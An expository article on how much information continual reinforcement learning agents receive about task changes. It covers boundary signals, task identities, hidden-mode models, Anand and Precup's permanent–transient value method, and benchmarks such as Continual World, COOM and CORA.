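# Known task boundaries and task-agnostic settings in the evaluation of continual reinforcement learning

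## What an agent can be told about a change of task

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can from its environment. Continual reinforcement learning studies agents that keep learning while the environment or the goals change. Researchers usually present this change as a sequence of tasks, each a stretch of experience with fixed rewards and dynamics. A task boundary is the moment when one task ends and the next begins. Some experimenters tell the agent only that the task has changed, some also tell it which task it now faces, and some tell it neither. These settings differ greatly in difficulty, and papers do not always use the same terms for them.

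### A grid world with two goals

*Prediction and Control in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Anand and Precup, 2023) uses a small example in which an agent moves around a six-by-six grid. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, and two goals, A and B, are in the top right corner. Reaching one goal gives a reward of +1, and reaching the other gives −1. An episode is one run from the start to a goal. The two rewards are swapped after every 50 episodes, and the experiment lasts 500 episodes, so there are nine swaps.

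The cell in which the agent stands is the state. Its actions are up, down, left and right. An action has the intended effect 90% of the time, and otherwise the agent moves at a right angle to it. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

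The discount factor γ is 0.95 in this grid. A value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy, and an action-value function gives it for each state and first action. If every move went in the intended direction, a cell five steps from the goal, which gives a reward of +1, would have a value of 0.95⁴, or about 0.81.

A Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model that Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020) set out in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. Its defining property is that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The grid satisfies this within each stretch of 50 episodes but not over all 500, because the same step into goal A earns a reward of +1 in episode 50 and −1 in episode 51. Such change over time is called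 non-stationarity. Only the rewards change in the grid, but in other environments the transition probabilities, observations or available actions may change too.

A single table of action values copes badly with the swap. Temporal-difference learning, the usual way to estimate values, moves each estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The last step into a goal has no next state, so the rule there becomes

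new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate),

where α is the learning rate. Suppose α shrinks as 1/n, with n the number of visits. The estimate then settles on the average of all rewards so far, and if the agent enters goal A equally often before and after swaps, that average is 0, which is wrong for both tasks. Suppose instead that α stays at 0.1. The estimate for goal A stands near +1 when the swap comes, needs seven visits at −1 each to fall below zero, and then goes on to erase what it held about the earlier task. Goal B meanwhile keeps its old estimate of about −1 until exploration, the trying of actions that look inferior, takes the agent there.

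Researchers call this the stability–plasticity dilemma. Stability is the ability to retain earlier learning, and plasticity is the ability to keep learning. A lack of stability shows up as forgetting, a fall in performance on a task between the end of its training and a later test. Anand and Precup point out that the conflict arises even with a table that has a separate entry for every state, so a bigger network does not remove it. They propose adding together two estimates, one that changes slowly and one that changes quickly.

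### Five levels of information

The swap after episode 50 happens regardless of what the agent is told, and the experimenter decides separately how much information about it to give the agent. Five levels, ordered from least to most information, cover most published work.

The agent can be told least when the stream is task-free, meaning it has no discrete tasks to report. Suppose goal A's reward falls steadily from +1 to −1 over several hundred episodes while goal B's rises from −1 to +1. No single episode marks the change, so the agent has no obvious time to save a copy of its table and no finished task to save it under. It can track the drift with a constant learning rate, or estimate the trend and extrapolate.

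In the next setting, the tasks are discrete, but the agent isn't told which one it is in. The rewards swap abruptly after episode 50, and the agent observes only its position and its reward. In this grid, one visit to either goal is enough to tell which rewards are in force, so an agent with a memory and some experience of both tasks can adapt after a single bad episode. Noisy rewards would make the inference slower, and an agent might take a long time to notice a change that affected only a rarely visited corner.

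The experimenter may instead send a boundary signal, a message at the start of episode 51 that the task has just changed, without identifying the new task. The agent then knows when to store its current table, raise its learning rate, or empty its replay buffer (a store of past experience from which it continues to train). Anand and Precup call this setting semi-continual reinforcement learning. In the grid, the signal is as useful as a label because there are only two tasks and they strictly alternate, so an agent could keep two tables and switch between them at every signal. This would not work with three or more tasks in random order.

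A task identity is a label such as "task 1" or "task 2". Some experimenters supply it only during training. The agent can then fill a separate table for each task, but in a later test it stands in the bottom left corner with two good tables and no indication of which to use. If the test consists of one episode, the agent has to guess, and its expected reward is zero when both tasks are equally likely. If the test runs longer, the agent can work out which table to use from the first reward.

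If the agent is also given the task's identity at test time, it uses the table that matches that label. Separate tables prevent forgetting entirely, but storage grows with the number of tasks, and someone must supply the label for as long as the agent is in use. A common version for neural networks is the multi-head network, which has a shared body and a separate output layer for each task. It protects less well against forgetting, because training on a new task can still change the body.

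An agent is task-aware if it receives the task identity during training, testing or both. It is task-agnostic if it receives neither the identity nor the boundary signal, even if discrete tasks exist. Training and testing are no longer distinct when the experimenter scores online return, the reward that the agent collects while it learns.

### The task as a hidden state

The swap can be described mathematically in two ways, which Khetarpal and colleagues regard as complementary. In the first, the reward function depends on time. In the second, the world's rules never change, but the agent does not observe part of the state. Under this second description, the state includes the agent's position and a hidden variable for which goal gives a reward of +1. This makes the grid a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model in which the agent's observations do not fully determine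 the state.

The hidden-mode Markov decision process, a special case of the partially observable MDP, fits task changes well. Choi, Yeung and Zhang defined it in 1999 in *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*. It consists of a small set of modes, each an ordinary MDP over the same states and actions. In mode m, action a leads from state s to s′ with probability Yₘ(s, a, s′) and has mean reward rₘ(s, a). The mode changes from m to n with a fixed probability Xₘₙ. The agent observes the state but not the mode. In their example, an elevator has a morning rush, an evening rush and quiet hours. The controller observes only requests for pick-up and drop-off, and has to infer the traffic pattern from them.

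Any such model is also a POMDP whose hidden states are the pairs (m, s), but the restricted form has fewer parameters to learn. With M modes, N states and K actions, it has N²MK + M² parameters, while the general form has M²N²K. With two modes, four actions and all 36 cells of the grid counted as states, the restricted form has 10,372 parameters and the general form has 20,736.

The saving depends on the assumption that Xₘₙ does not depend on the agent's actions. Nothing the elevator does, for example, can cause an emergency meeting on the tenth floor. The grid satisfies this assumption when time is counted in episodes, since the swap comes at episode 51 however the agent behaves. It does not quite satisfy it when time is counted in steps, because an agent that reaches the goals faster also reaches the swap sooner. In many real settings the agent's behaviour does drive the change, as when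 a machine wears out faster under rough handling. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) calls this active non-stationarity and classes hidden-mode models as passive. Choi and colleagues had already acknowledged that actions can affect the modes, and suggested modelling the mode changes in such cases with an MDP that includes the agent's actions.

A hidden mode that switches with probability 1/50 after each episode lasts 50 episodes on average, but single stretches vary widely, and how long the current one has lasted does not help predict when it will end. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes a semi-Markov variant in which each mode lasts for a randomly drawn duration. The grid is the special case in which that duration is always 50 episodes, so an agent that can count could learn the schedule and foresee every swap. An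 experimenter who wants the boundaries to stay hidden should therefore vary the length of the tasks.

An agent's policy can depend only on what the agent observes. *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Caccia, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) splits the state into an observed part and a hidden part, the task. Without a task label, the policy has to depend on the history of observations, actions and rewards, written π(a | history). With the label, it becomes π(a | state, task). The label turns the partially observed problem (a POMDP) into an ordinary MDP with 72 states instead of 36, and the agent no longer needs past rewards to choose an action. This holds only if nothing else is hidden, so an agent that has the label but a faulty camera still faces a POMDP.

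Simple counting shows the difference. Take an agent that has already mastered both tasks, ignore moves that go astray, and add up the rewards over 500 episodes without discounting:

- A frozen policy π(a | state) that always heads for goal A collects +1 in 250 episodes and −1 in the other 250, for a total of 0. No other frozen policy of this form does better, since whatever it gains in one task it loses in the other.
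- A policy π(a | history) that starts with the right goal and changes goals after every −1 loses one episode at each of the nine swaps. It collects 491 − 9 = 482.
- A policy π(a | state, task) collects all 500.

For an agent that knows both tasks, the label adds at most 18 points in this grid, while memory adds 482. An agent that is still learning depends on its history even without explicit memory, because past rewards have shaped its table or weights. That dependence ends when the experimenter freezes the weights for a test. A frozen network without memory or a label cannot solve both tasks, however well it adapted during training.

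Caccia and colleagues define task-agnostic continual reinforcement learning as a narrower class of hidden-mode problems, in which the hidden task never returns to an earlier value and the score covers performance on all tasks. The grid is a hidden-mode problem, but it falls outside this class because it returns to each task every 100 episodes.

### The vocabulary and its shifts

The phrase "task-agnostic continual learning" came into reinforcement learning from work on image classifiers. In *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes*, Zeno, Golan and colleagues (2018) complained that many papers mixed results from different scenarios without defining them. They proposed asking whether the boundaries between tasks are well defined, whether the algorithm is given the task identity during training, whether it is given the identity at test, and whether the tasks share an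 output layer. They also distinguished two ways in which a boundary can be undefined. Applied to the grid, the odds of an episode using one reward layout rather than the other might shift gradually, or the rewards themselves might pass through intermediate values.

*Sequoia* (Normandin, Golemo and colleagues, 2021) is a software framework that orders continual-learning settings by how much they assume, using a generalised hidden-mode model. Continuous task-agnostic learning assumes the least, and its hidden context can drift. Discrete task-agnostic learning adds clear boundaries that the agent does not observe. Incremental learning adds a binary boundary signal, which equals 1 when the context has just changed and 0 otherwise. Task-incremental learning also reveals the context. A method that works with fewer assumptions also runs in every setting that grants more, so an experimenter can score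 one method with and without the signal. The reverse does not hold, because a method that waits for the signal cannot respond to a change in settings that do not provide it.

Later authors use "task-aware" in different senses. Caccia and colleagues call a method task-aware if it observes the task label. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Zuffer, Burke and Harandi, 2025) calls an agent task-aware if it knows of the transition, so an agent that receives a boundary signal but no label also counts.

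| What the agent receives | Zeno and colleagues | Normandin and colleagues | Caccia and colleagues | Zuffer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the environment drifts | task-agnostic | continuous task-agnostic | not covered | not covered |
| Nothing; tasks are discrete | task-agnostic | discrete task-agnostic | task-agnostic | task-agnostic |
| Boundary signal only | no separate scenario | incremental | not task-aware | task-aware |
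| Identity in training only | domain or class learning | no separate rung | not covered | task-aware |
| Identity in training and at test | task learning | task-incremental | task-aware | task-aware |

*A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses another criterion. Its formal comparison of scenarios defines task-agnostic learning by the absence of the task index at evaluation, so an agent that had task labels throughout training would qualify. In its stricter prose description, the agent trains without full knowledge of the labels. The survey lists "task-free" reinforcement learning separately, as future work on agents that learn without any explicit tasks.

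"Task-free" is the least stable of these terms. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) treats it as a synonym of task-agnostic and defines both by the lack of task identities in training. In *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a task-free stream typically still has a discrete set of underlying tasks, with gradual transitions between them. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025) requires that boundaries be absent in both training and test. *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (2026) defines the term without any assumption about boundaries, but its experiments use discrete tasks that blur into one another. The terms "boundary-aware" and "boundary-agnostic", from *Energy-Based Models for Continual Learning* (2020), refer directly to boundaries, but the paper's boundary-agnostic setting also combines gradual change with the lack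 of a boundary signal. "Semi-continual" has kept its meaning better, and *Permanent and Transient Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Anand and Precup, 2026) still uses it for known task boundaries. Because the labels vary so much, a reader of a published evaluation should check what the agent received, in training and at test, before relying on the name of the setting.

### Episode boundaries and resets

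Episode boundaries differ from task boundaries. In the grid, only nine of the 499 gaps between episodes are task boundaries. The agent observes every gap because it finds itself back in the bottom left corner. If its designer knows that tasks change only between episodes, even a task-agnostic agent can use these gaps and never look for a change partway through an episode. Some methods make this assumption. LILAC, a method that Pan and colleagues review, models a hidden parameter that shifts from one episode to the next. Pan and colleagues name relaxing episodic boundaries as a goal for later work.

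Anand and Precup also test their method on JellyBeanWorld, an unbounded grid of collectable items, where the task changes every 150,000 steps. In another of their experiments, the agent plays small video games, and a random draw picks one of three games every 500,000 steps. The draw can pick the same game twice in a row, in which case a signal that the task had changed would be false.

A third kind of event is a physical reset, in which a person or mechanism puts a robot and its objects back where they started. Zuffer and colleagues mention the need for regular resets as one reason why learning methods that require many trials suit simulators better than physical robots. A reset usually ends an episode without changing the task. A walking robot's task can also change with no reset, as when it steps from carpet onto ice. "Reset" has an unrelated meaning when applied to the learner. The "reset"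 baselines in Anand and Precup's experiments set the agent's weights back at each task switch, while the grid continues with its new rewards. Such a baseline needs the boundary signal, which an ordinary return to the start cell does not provide.

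## Deciding whether to assume known boundaries

Whoever sets up the grid world has to decide whether to signal the task boundary to the agent at the start of episode 51. Experimenters who do so give four main reasons: the signal makes proofs possible, it lets them measure retention and adaptation separately, many existing methods cannot run without it, and earlier experiments used it. Some of these reasons support signaling the agent less than they seem to, because an experimenter can know where the boundary is without telling the agent.

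### Why experimenters send the signal

One argument for assuming known boundaries is that the full problem is hard to study without simplification. Khetarpal and colleagues call studying the full non-stationary setting at once a significant challenge. Anand and Precup describe fully continual reinforcement learning as poorly understood in theory, with even its basic set-up in dispute, and in 2023 they assumed known boundaries "to facilitate the theoretical analysis". Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, list the assumption among the conveniences of current experiments, along with episodic resets and tuning settings over an agent's complete lifetime. A proof may need known boundaries at a particular step, but a simulation in the same paper needs them only if its purpose is to check the theorem.

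One good reason to use discrete tasks is that they let the experimenter measure adaptation and retention separately. With a sharp switch, adaptation can be measured from the episodes just after it, and retention by testing the agent on tasks it is not currently facing. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* defends the task-based setting for this reason, as a way to study one aspect at a time under controlled conditions. But only the experimenter needs to know the boundaries to make these measurements. Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* that a network with one output layer that trains on whatever arrives does not use the division into tasks, and an experimenter can still compute its forgetting afterwards. The agent needs to be told of a switch only if part of its design has to act at that point.

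The third reason is that an evaluation with hidden boundaries has to leave out or alter many well-known baselines. One is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which discourages changes to the weights that mattered for earlier tasks and in its standard form identifies those weights at each boundary. According to *A Study of Continual Learning Methods for Q-Learning* (2022), virtually all existing continual-learning methods depend on known boundaries and cannot detect them. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) describes what several families of methods require. Distillation methods train a network to imitate an earlier copy of itself, and need the boundary to decide when to take a new copy. Methods that change the network's architecture need to know when a task has finished. Replay methods can do without boundaries if they fill their buffer by reservoir sampling, which gives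 every past sample the same chance of being kept, so "virtually all" is somewhat too strong.

In the Q-learning study, two continual-learning methods beat ordinary experience replay when task boundaries were known and abrupt. But according to the study, such boundaries are uncommon in reinforcement learning, and without them many of these methods might be unusable or need a major redesign.

Precedent is the weakest reason to assume known boundaries. *Continual Task Learning through Adaptive Policy Self-Composition* (2024) assumes that the agent knows the boundaries and the task identities, "as is standard in the literature". One source of this standard is *Continual World* (2021), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks that relies on task boundaries, gives each task its own output layer and reveals the number of tasks in advance. Its designers list the boundaries as a limitation and want later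 versions to test whether agents can infer the task. Later papers that adopt the protocol also adopt its separate output layers, which the designers chose partly for simplicity and partly because they performed better than feeding the network a code for the current task.

### Two senses of comparability

Papers that assume known boundaries for the sake of comparison may do so to give every method in the experiment the same information or to follow the same protocol as past work.

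*Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Gaussian Mixture Replay* (2021), a paper on image classification, gives comparability as its reason for assuming known boundaries: "Due to an easier comparison, we specify task boundaries for both". The two methods are EWC and the paper's own Gaussian Mixture Replay, which generates samples of earlier data and trains on them. EWC needs to be given the boundaries, but a separate experiment in the paper shows that Gaussian Mixture Replay can detect them itself. Specifying the boundaries for both methods gave them equal information, but it also left boundary detection out of the comparison, and Gaussian Mixture Replay would have to do that in use.

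Two methods can follow the same protocol and still use different information. Suppose a benchmark offers every method a task label. A published method uses the label and scores 0.70, while a new method ignores it and scores 0.65 on the same tasks, in the same order and with the same number of training steps. A reader cannot tell whether the new method scored lower because it learns less well or because it used less information. If it had scored 0.75, the reader would know that it did better without the label, but not how much the label would have added to its score.

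Studies that use the same benchmark may still follow different protocols. Researchers run Split-CIFAR-100, an image benchmark, with anywhere from 2 to 50 classes per task, and often draw the classes and their order again for each run. Korte and colleagues found that every benchmark they reviewed fixes whether the learner receives a signal at each task switch, but that the choice is not always documented. Protocols that look different can also supply the same information. When tasks never repeat, an agent that receives only a boundary signal can number the tasks by counting the signals. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* therefore treats relying on task boundaries and relying on task identities as logically equivalent in such sequences.

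Some evaluations give all methods equal information by withholding task boundaries from every one of them. *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (2026) excludes methods that need visible boundaries, on the ground that a continual learner should discover the segmentation of its experience. It includes a competing method that adds new sub-networks, called experts, and makes that method use its own reconstruction error to decide when to add one. Both systems then have the same information, but readers cannot see how they would compare with the excluded methods. Equal information also does not make a stream equally suitable for every method. The competitor still expects each task to last long enough for an expert to settle, but the image class here changes every five samples.

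### A method built around the signal

Anand and Precup liken their semi-continual setting to multi-task learning without assumptions about task labels or how the tasks are distributed. Their 2023 method for this setting is a detailed example of how an agent can use a boundary signal.

The value of a state is the sum of a slowly changing permanent part P and a quickly changing transient part T:

V(s) = P(s) + T(s).

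After every step from state Sₜ to Sₜ₊₁, the agent computes the usual temporal-difference error from the sum, but corrects only the transient part:

δ = Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)

T(Sₜ) ← T(Sₜ) + αδ

It also stores the visited states in a buffer. When the boundary signal arrives, the agent goes through the buffer and moves the permanent part a small step towards the full estimate it held at the end of the task:

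P(S) ← P(S) + ᾱ(V(S) − P(S)).

Here ᾱ is a second, smaller learning rate. This transfer is called consolidation. The agent then sets T to zero everywhere, empties the buffer and starts the new task. Each update also includes the gradient of the part being changed if a neural network replaces the table. The same scheme applies to action values when the agent has to choose actions.

By episode 50, the estimate for the last step into goal A is near +1. Suppose P began at 0 and consolidation moves it a tenth of the way in total, to 0.1. After the reset, the agent's estimate is 0.1, and with α = 0.1 the first reward of −1 changes it to 0.1 + 0.1 × (−1 − 0.1) = −0.01. It falls below zero after one visit, whereas the single table needed seven. The agent also stops avoiding goal B, because resetting the transient part removes most of that goal's old estimate of −1.

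Over many swaps, P settles near 0, the average over the two tasks. That average is useless as a final estimate, but it is a much better starting point for further learning than an estimate that is right for the opposite task.

Anand and Precup prove that within a single task, the sum V matches ordinary temporal-difference learning exactly if both start from the same values and use the same samples and learning rates. Their method therefore differs from ordinary temporal-difference learning only in what it does when the task switches, so it depends on the boundary signal.

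### What the theorems prove

Theorems 5 to 8 concern what the permanent part learns and how it helps. They assume that there are N tasks and that each new task is drawn independently from a fixed distribution, which is not part of the definition of semi-continual learning. They cover only prediction, meaning the estimation of values under a fixed policy, and only the tabular case.

By Theorem 5, with suitably shrinking learning rates, P converges to the average of the tasks' true value functions, E[v_τ], where τ is the randomly drawn task. By Theorem 6, this average minimises the expected squared error on a new task before the agent has any data from it. Theorems 7 and 8 apply to an agent that has fully learned some task i and then moves to a randomly drawn one. By Theorem 7, after enough steps, ordinary temporal-difference learning has a larger expected error on the old task i than the permanent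 part does. By Theorem 8, the new method has a tighter upper bound on its expected error on the new task early in that task. Anand and Precup acknowledge that a tighter bound does not guarantee a lower error at every step.

The proof of Theorem 8 applies the same rate of shrinkage to both methods, so the whole advantage comes from where they start. Let v̄ be the average value function. When the new task is independent of the old one, the ordinary method's expected starting error splits into two parts:

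E‖v_τ − vᵢ‖² = E‖v_τ − v̄‖² + ‖v̄ − vᵢ‖².

The new method starts from v̄ and has only the first part. Suppose both tasks are equally likely. For the step into goal A, starting at 0 gives a squared error of 1 whichever task comes next. Starting at +1 gives a squared error of 0 if the old task repeats and 4 if it does not, for an average of 2.

The independence assumption matters a great deal here. If goal A's reward fell from task to task through 1, 0.9 and 0.8, resetting at the signal would do harm. An agent that kept its old estimate would start each new task with a squared error of only 0.01, while one that reset to a long-run average of 0 would start with 0.64 or more. The grid world also violates the assumption, because its two tasks strictly alternate, but this helps the new method because the old estimate is always wrong, with a squared error of 4.

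The proof of Theorem 5 relies on the boundary signal. Because the agent consolidates once per task, each consolidation adds one independent draw to the average. If it consolidated twice within a task, the second update would repeat a draw, and the proof would no longer apply as written.

Anand and Precup also checked the prediction on a toy problem that does draw its tasks independently, with seven tasks of seven states each. After one task, their method and ordinary temporal-difference learning had the same error. The gap between their errors grew with the number of task switches and with the distance between the tasks' value functions.

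### Experiments with the signal

The semi-continual experiments cover prediction and control (learning a policy). In all of them, the task switches at regular intervals, which changes the rewards but not the movement rules.

| Environment | Learned | Episodes | Task changes after every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 grid, table or linear features | values | 500 | 50 |
| 5×5 grid shown as images, neural network | values | 1,000 | 100 |
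| Continuous square, linear features | values | 2,000 | 200 |
| Four rooms, neural network | values | 750 | 75 |
| 6×6 grid, table | policy | 500 | 50 |
| Two rooms, neural network | policy | 2,500 | 500 |

Each result averages 30 random seeds. The baselines are ordinary temporal-difference learning or Q-learning (its counterpart for action values), each in one version that keeps its weights when the task switches and one that resets them. The reset versions needed many samples after every switch because the reset erased everything they had learned. The versions without a reset made large errors just after a switch, and their errors on other tasks rose while they learned the current one. The permanent–transient method did well on both the current task and the others.

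It is hard to say how much of this gain comes from the signal and how much from splitting the value function. In the tabular experiments, the ordinary baseline ignores the signal, while the new method uses it to decide when to consolidate. The reset baseline also uses the signal, but only crudely. A baseline that made moderate use of it, for instance by raising its learning rate for a few episodes, would have been a closer match. In the neural-network experiments, even the baseline without a reset makes some use of the signal, since all methods empty their replay buffers when the task changes.

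### The same method without the signal

Anand and Precup removed the assumption of known boundaries by replacing the boundary signal with a timer. The agent consolidates every k steps, regardless of when the task changes, and then multiplies the transient part by a factor λ between 0 and 1 instead of setting it to zero. If λ = 0 and k equals the length of a task, this is the same as the earlier algorithm.

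The decay is a compromise, because a timer also goes off in the middle of tasks. In the earlier example of the step into goal A, P = 0 and T = 1, and consolidation raises P to 0.1. A full reset would then cut a correct estimate from 1 to 0.1, while λ = 0.75 leaves it at 0.85. But if the timer goes off exactly at a swap, the agent keeps 0.85 of the old estimate and needs six bad visits to bring it below zero, compared with one after a full reset.

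They tested many pairs of k and λ on the 6×6 grid with the boundary hidden. Frequent consolidation worked best with a λ near 1, and infrequent consolidation allowed a stronger decay. Performance dropped only slightly when they consolidated much more or much less often than the task changed. Most pairs beat Q-learning, and every k they tried had at least one λ that did. This is better evidence for the split than the experiments with the boundary signal, because here neither method received that signal. It doesn't prove that the method needs no knowledge of the schedule, because they chose the best learning rate for each pair on the same sequence of task switches they used for testing.

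The larger experiments used a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network. Anand and Precup's version split the usual number of parameters between a permanent and a transient network. In JellyBeanWorld, the unbounded grid of items, the rewards for red and blue items alternated between −1 and +2 from task to task over 2.1 million steps. The agent consolidated every 10,000 steps, or 15 times per task. One baseline was a multi-head DQN that received the task identity and emptied its replay buffer at each task switch. Anand and Precup expected its performance to be an upper limit.

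Over 30 seeds, the permanent–transient network beat every baseline, including the informed one, a multi-head network. In the tuning runs, which used three seeds, the best settings earned 0.268 reward per step for the new method, 0.247 for the multi-head network and 0.192 for the uninformed baseline, a plain DQN. The new method's lead was therefore much smaller over the informed baseline than over the uninformed one. It was also tuned more extensively, with 60 combinations of settings compared with four learning rates for each baseline. In the MinAtar experiment, which used three small video games, the new method again came first, but by a smaller margin.

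Anand and Precup attribute the multi-head network's weaker performance to its shared body, which keeps changing while the agent learns one task, so the output layer for the other task no longer fits it when that task returns. They add that the result might differ with much larger networks, or with a body trained beforehand and then frozen. A baseline that is given task identities can therefore lose because of its design, which does not show that task identities are worthless. The new method's split helps most when the network is small for its environment. When they doubled the plain DQN's capacity, it learned slowly at first, but it caught up with the new method and was still level with it after 6 million steps.

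### The 2026 follow-up

In their 2026 paper, Anand and Precup no longer require the permanent and transient parts to use the same features. They assume known boundaries for the theory and the small illustrations, but hide them in the large experiments. They use known boundaries in the illustrations so that they can analyse the permanent part's retention and the transient part's adaptation separately.

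The illustrations do keep the two separate. In a chain of 20 states, the permanent part's error on other tasks fell almost to zero after one task when it used only the features that all tasks share. When it used every feature, it kept shifting towards the task that had just ended. In a control problem with seven states, the version with separate features readjusted within five episodes of each switch. Because the permanent part updates only at a boundary here, the agent needed the boundary signal for this analysis.

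The new convergence theorem extends the guarantees from tables to linear function approximation, in which an estimate is a weighted sum of features. It shows that the expected updates of both the permanent and transient parts converge to a unique fixed point, again assuming observable boundaries and independently drawn tasks. The proof keeps the permanent weights fixed while the transient weights converge on one task, then averages over tasks, so each task must also last long enough for that convergence. The chain illustration breaks the independence assumption because a quarter of each task's weight carries over to the next and the rest is noise.

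The main large-scale test is an image task with five states. The best action changes every 100,000 steps over a 600,000-step run, without the agent being told. The new method did better than every baseline across 30 seeds. It also learned faster than the strongest baseline in Craftax-Classic, a survival game with 22 achievements. That game has no scheduled task switches, so it tests learning in a rich environment more than coping with hidden boundaries.

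The appendix shows that EWC, one of the baselines in the image task, received no boundary signal either. It updated its record of important weights every 32 steps, as a moving average with a smoothing factor of 0.99, instead of recording them at the end of each task. This gave the compared methods the same information, but it also changed what EWC does. If each update keeps 99% of the old record, half of it is gone after about 2,200 steps, and after 100,000 steps on a new task practically nothing remains from the previous one. Such a penalty slows recent changes but hardly protects earlier tasks. EWC did not change the underlying algorithm's performance in this experiment, but that finding applies only to the moving-average version, not to EWC with a boundary signal.

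Anand and Precup ran a separate adaptation test for methods that need to know task boundaries. Each agent trained on one task for 250,000 steps and then had 50,000 steps on a new one. Three competitors were told when the task switched. CompoNet froze its old policy and added a new module that could draw on it, another network reset its final layer, and a third reset all its layers. The new method received no signal and still adapted fastest, which is a stronger result than a win on equal terms. However, the test included only one switch, so CompoNet had only one earlier policy to draw on. The test also did not measure what any agent remembered of the first task.

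| Experiment | What the permanent–transient method received | What its competitors received |
|---|---|---|
| Small environments, 2023 | boundary signal | boundary signal, which some of them ignored |
| JellyBeanWorld and MinAtar, 2023 | nothing | task identity for the multi-head network, nothing for the others |
| Image task, 2026 | nothing | nothing |
| Adaptation test, 2026 | nothing | boundary signal |

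### Choosing for a new evaluation

The best guide to whether a test should assume known boundaries is the information the agent will receive in use. In some deployments, an operator announces the change. A technician who switches a packing robot to a new product has to tell the robot, so a test that hid the switch would be harder than the real problem. The simulated household chores in *CORA* (2021), a set of benchmarks, are another example. They all take place in the same few rooms, so the agent's view does not reveal which chore it should do. The benchmark therefore shows the agent images of the subgoals.

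How the operator phrases the announcement also matters. Meinert and colleagues exclude boundary signals from their ideal test, but they allow an instruction from a person as part of ordinary interaction if it conveys a desired outcome and does not expose an externally defined task or boundary. This would permit "put the cup in the sink" but not "task 3 starts now". In a small benchmark, an agent that always sees the same instruction with the same task can treat even a permitted instruction as a task label. Varying the wording or the images makes this harder.

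An operator also announces only some changes. The technician reports the new product but not the worn gripper or the change in lighting, and may report the product a few minutes late. An evaluation for such a deployment should include the announcements an operator would make, with realistic delays and omissions, and leave the agent to detect the other changes.

If an agent will not be told when tasks change in deployment, giving it a boundary signal in experiments needs another justification, such as a convergence proof or an analysis of a component that acts only at boundaries. The experimenter should then describe the result as semi-continual and not extend it to agents that receive no signal. Measuring forgetting does not justify the signal, because the experimenter can log the boundary times without giving them to the agent.

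Baselines that need the boundary signal can still be included in an evaluation with hidden boundaries, as CompoNet was, as long as the paper states what information each method received. If a method without this information beats one that had it, the information cannot explain the win, but a win for the informed method could come from its design, the information, or both. If comparison with older results is essential, the experimenter can run the new method once under the old protocol and once with the boundaries hidden, keeping the tasks and training budget the same.

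## Choosing a test environment

Hiding the task boundary can make a test much harder in one environment and barely change it in another. Most published environments are one of two kinds. Some string together existing tasks and switch abruptly from each to the next. Others put the agent in a single world that keeps changing, or that is too big to master, and impose no tasks. The two kinds overlap, because experimenters sometimes add scheduled switches to a world that has none of its own.

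### Sequences of existing tasks

*Continual World* takes ten tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks such as hammering, closing a faucet and unplugging a peg. The agent trains on each task for one million steps. The benchmark uses tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard to learn in that many steps, and orders them so that the benefit of earlier learning varies widely. For final results, *Continual World* recommends a 20-task version, which runs the same ten tasks twice and takes about 100 hours on an eight-core machine.

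Besides the boundaries and the number of tasks, the agent receives the task's identity in training and in tests. The training code also empties the replay buffer at every task switch. PackNet, one of the methods the designers tested, uses the boundaries, the number of tasks and the task's identity. It reserves a fixed share of the network for each task, freezes that share when the task ends, and needs the identity at test time to pick the right share. On the 20-task version, it reached an average success rate of 0.80, compared with 0.60 for EWC and 0.05 for a network that continued training without a continual-learning method.

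When the ten tasks repeat, they get new output layers. The label is, in effect, a position in the sequence. Hammering is task 1 and later task 11, and the agent has no indication that these are the same task. Forward transfer was lower in the second round than in the first for every method. Testing whether labels help an agent recognise a returning task would require reusing the old label.

*COOM*, by Tomilin, Fang and colleagues, has eight scenarios built on the engine of the video game Doom. The agent sees each scenario in first person and trains on it for 200,000 steps. In the "cross-domain" sequences, the goal is always to shoot enemies, while the textures, enemies and obstacles change. In the "cross-objective" sequences, the goals also change and can conflict, since one scenario rewards attacking enemies and another rewards hiding from them. A sequence has 4, 8 or 16 tasks, and the 16-task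 version repeats the eight-task one. According to Meinert and colleagues, COOM, like Continual World, provides task boundaries and task identities, which either select an output layer or enter the network as an input.

COOM's scores run from 0 for a random agent to 1 for an agent fully trained on the task. On the eight cross-objective tasks, the best method averaged 0.89 and plain continued training averaged 0.44. On harder versions of the same eight tasks, no method exceeded 0.20.

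Methods also rank differently on COOM and Continual World. An agent that kept all its past experience and continued training on it scored 0.12 on Continual World, compared with PackNet's 0.80. On each of COOM's two four-task sequences, it scored 0.89, close to PackNet's 0.92 and 0.87. The two benchmarks' sequences differ in both length and content, so the cause is unclear, but a ranking from one benchmark may not hold on another.

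*CORA* groups its task sequences by source. Six Atari games run for 50 million frames each per round, over five rounds, for a total of 1.5 billion frames. Six games from Procgen, which generates its levels at random, run for 5 million frames each per round. MiniHack, based on the dungeon game NetHack, supplies 15 navigation tasks, and the simulated household chores mentioned earlier make up the last group. All tasks within a group have the same observation format and number of actions, so they can share a single output layer.

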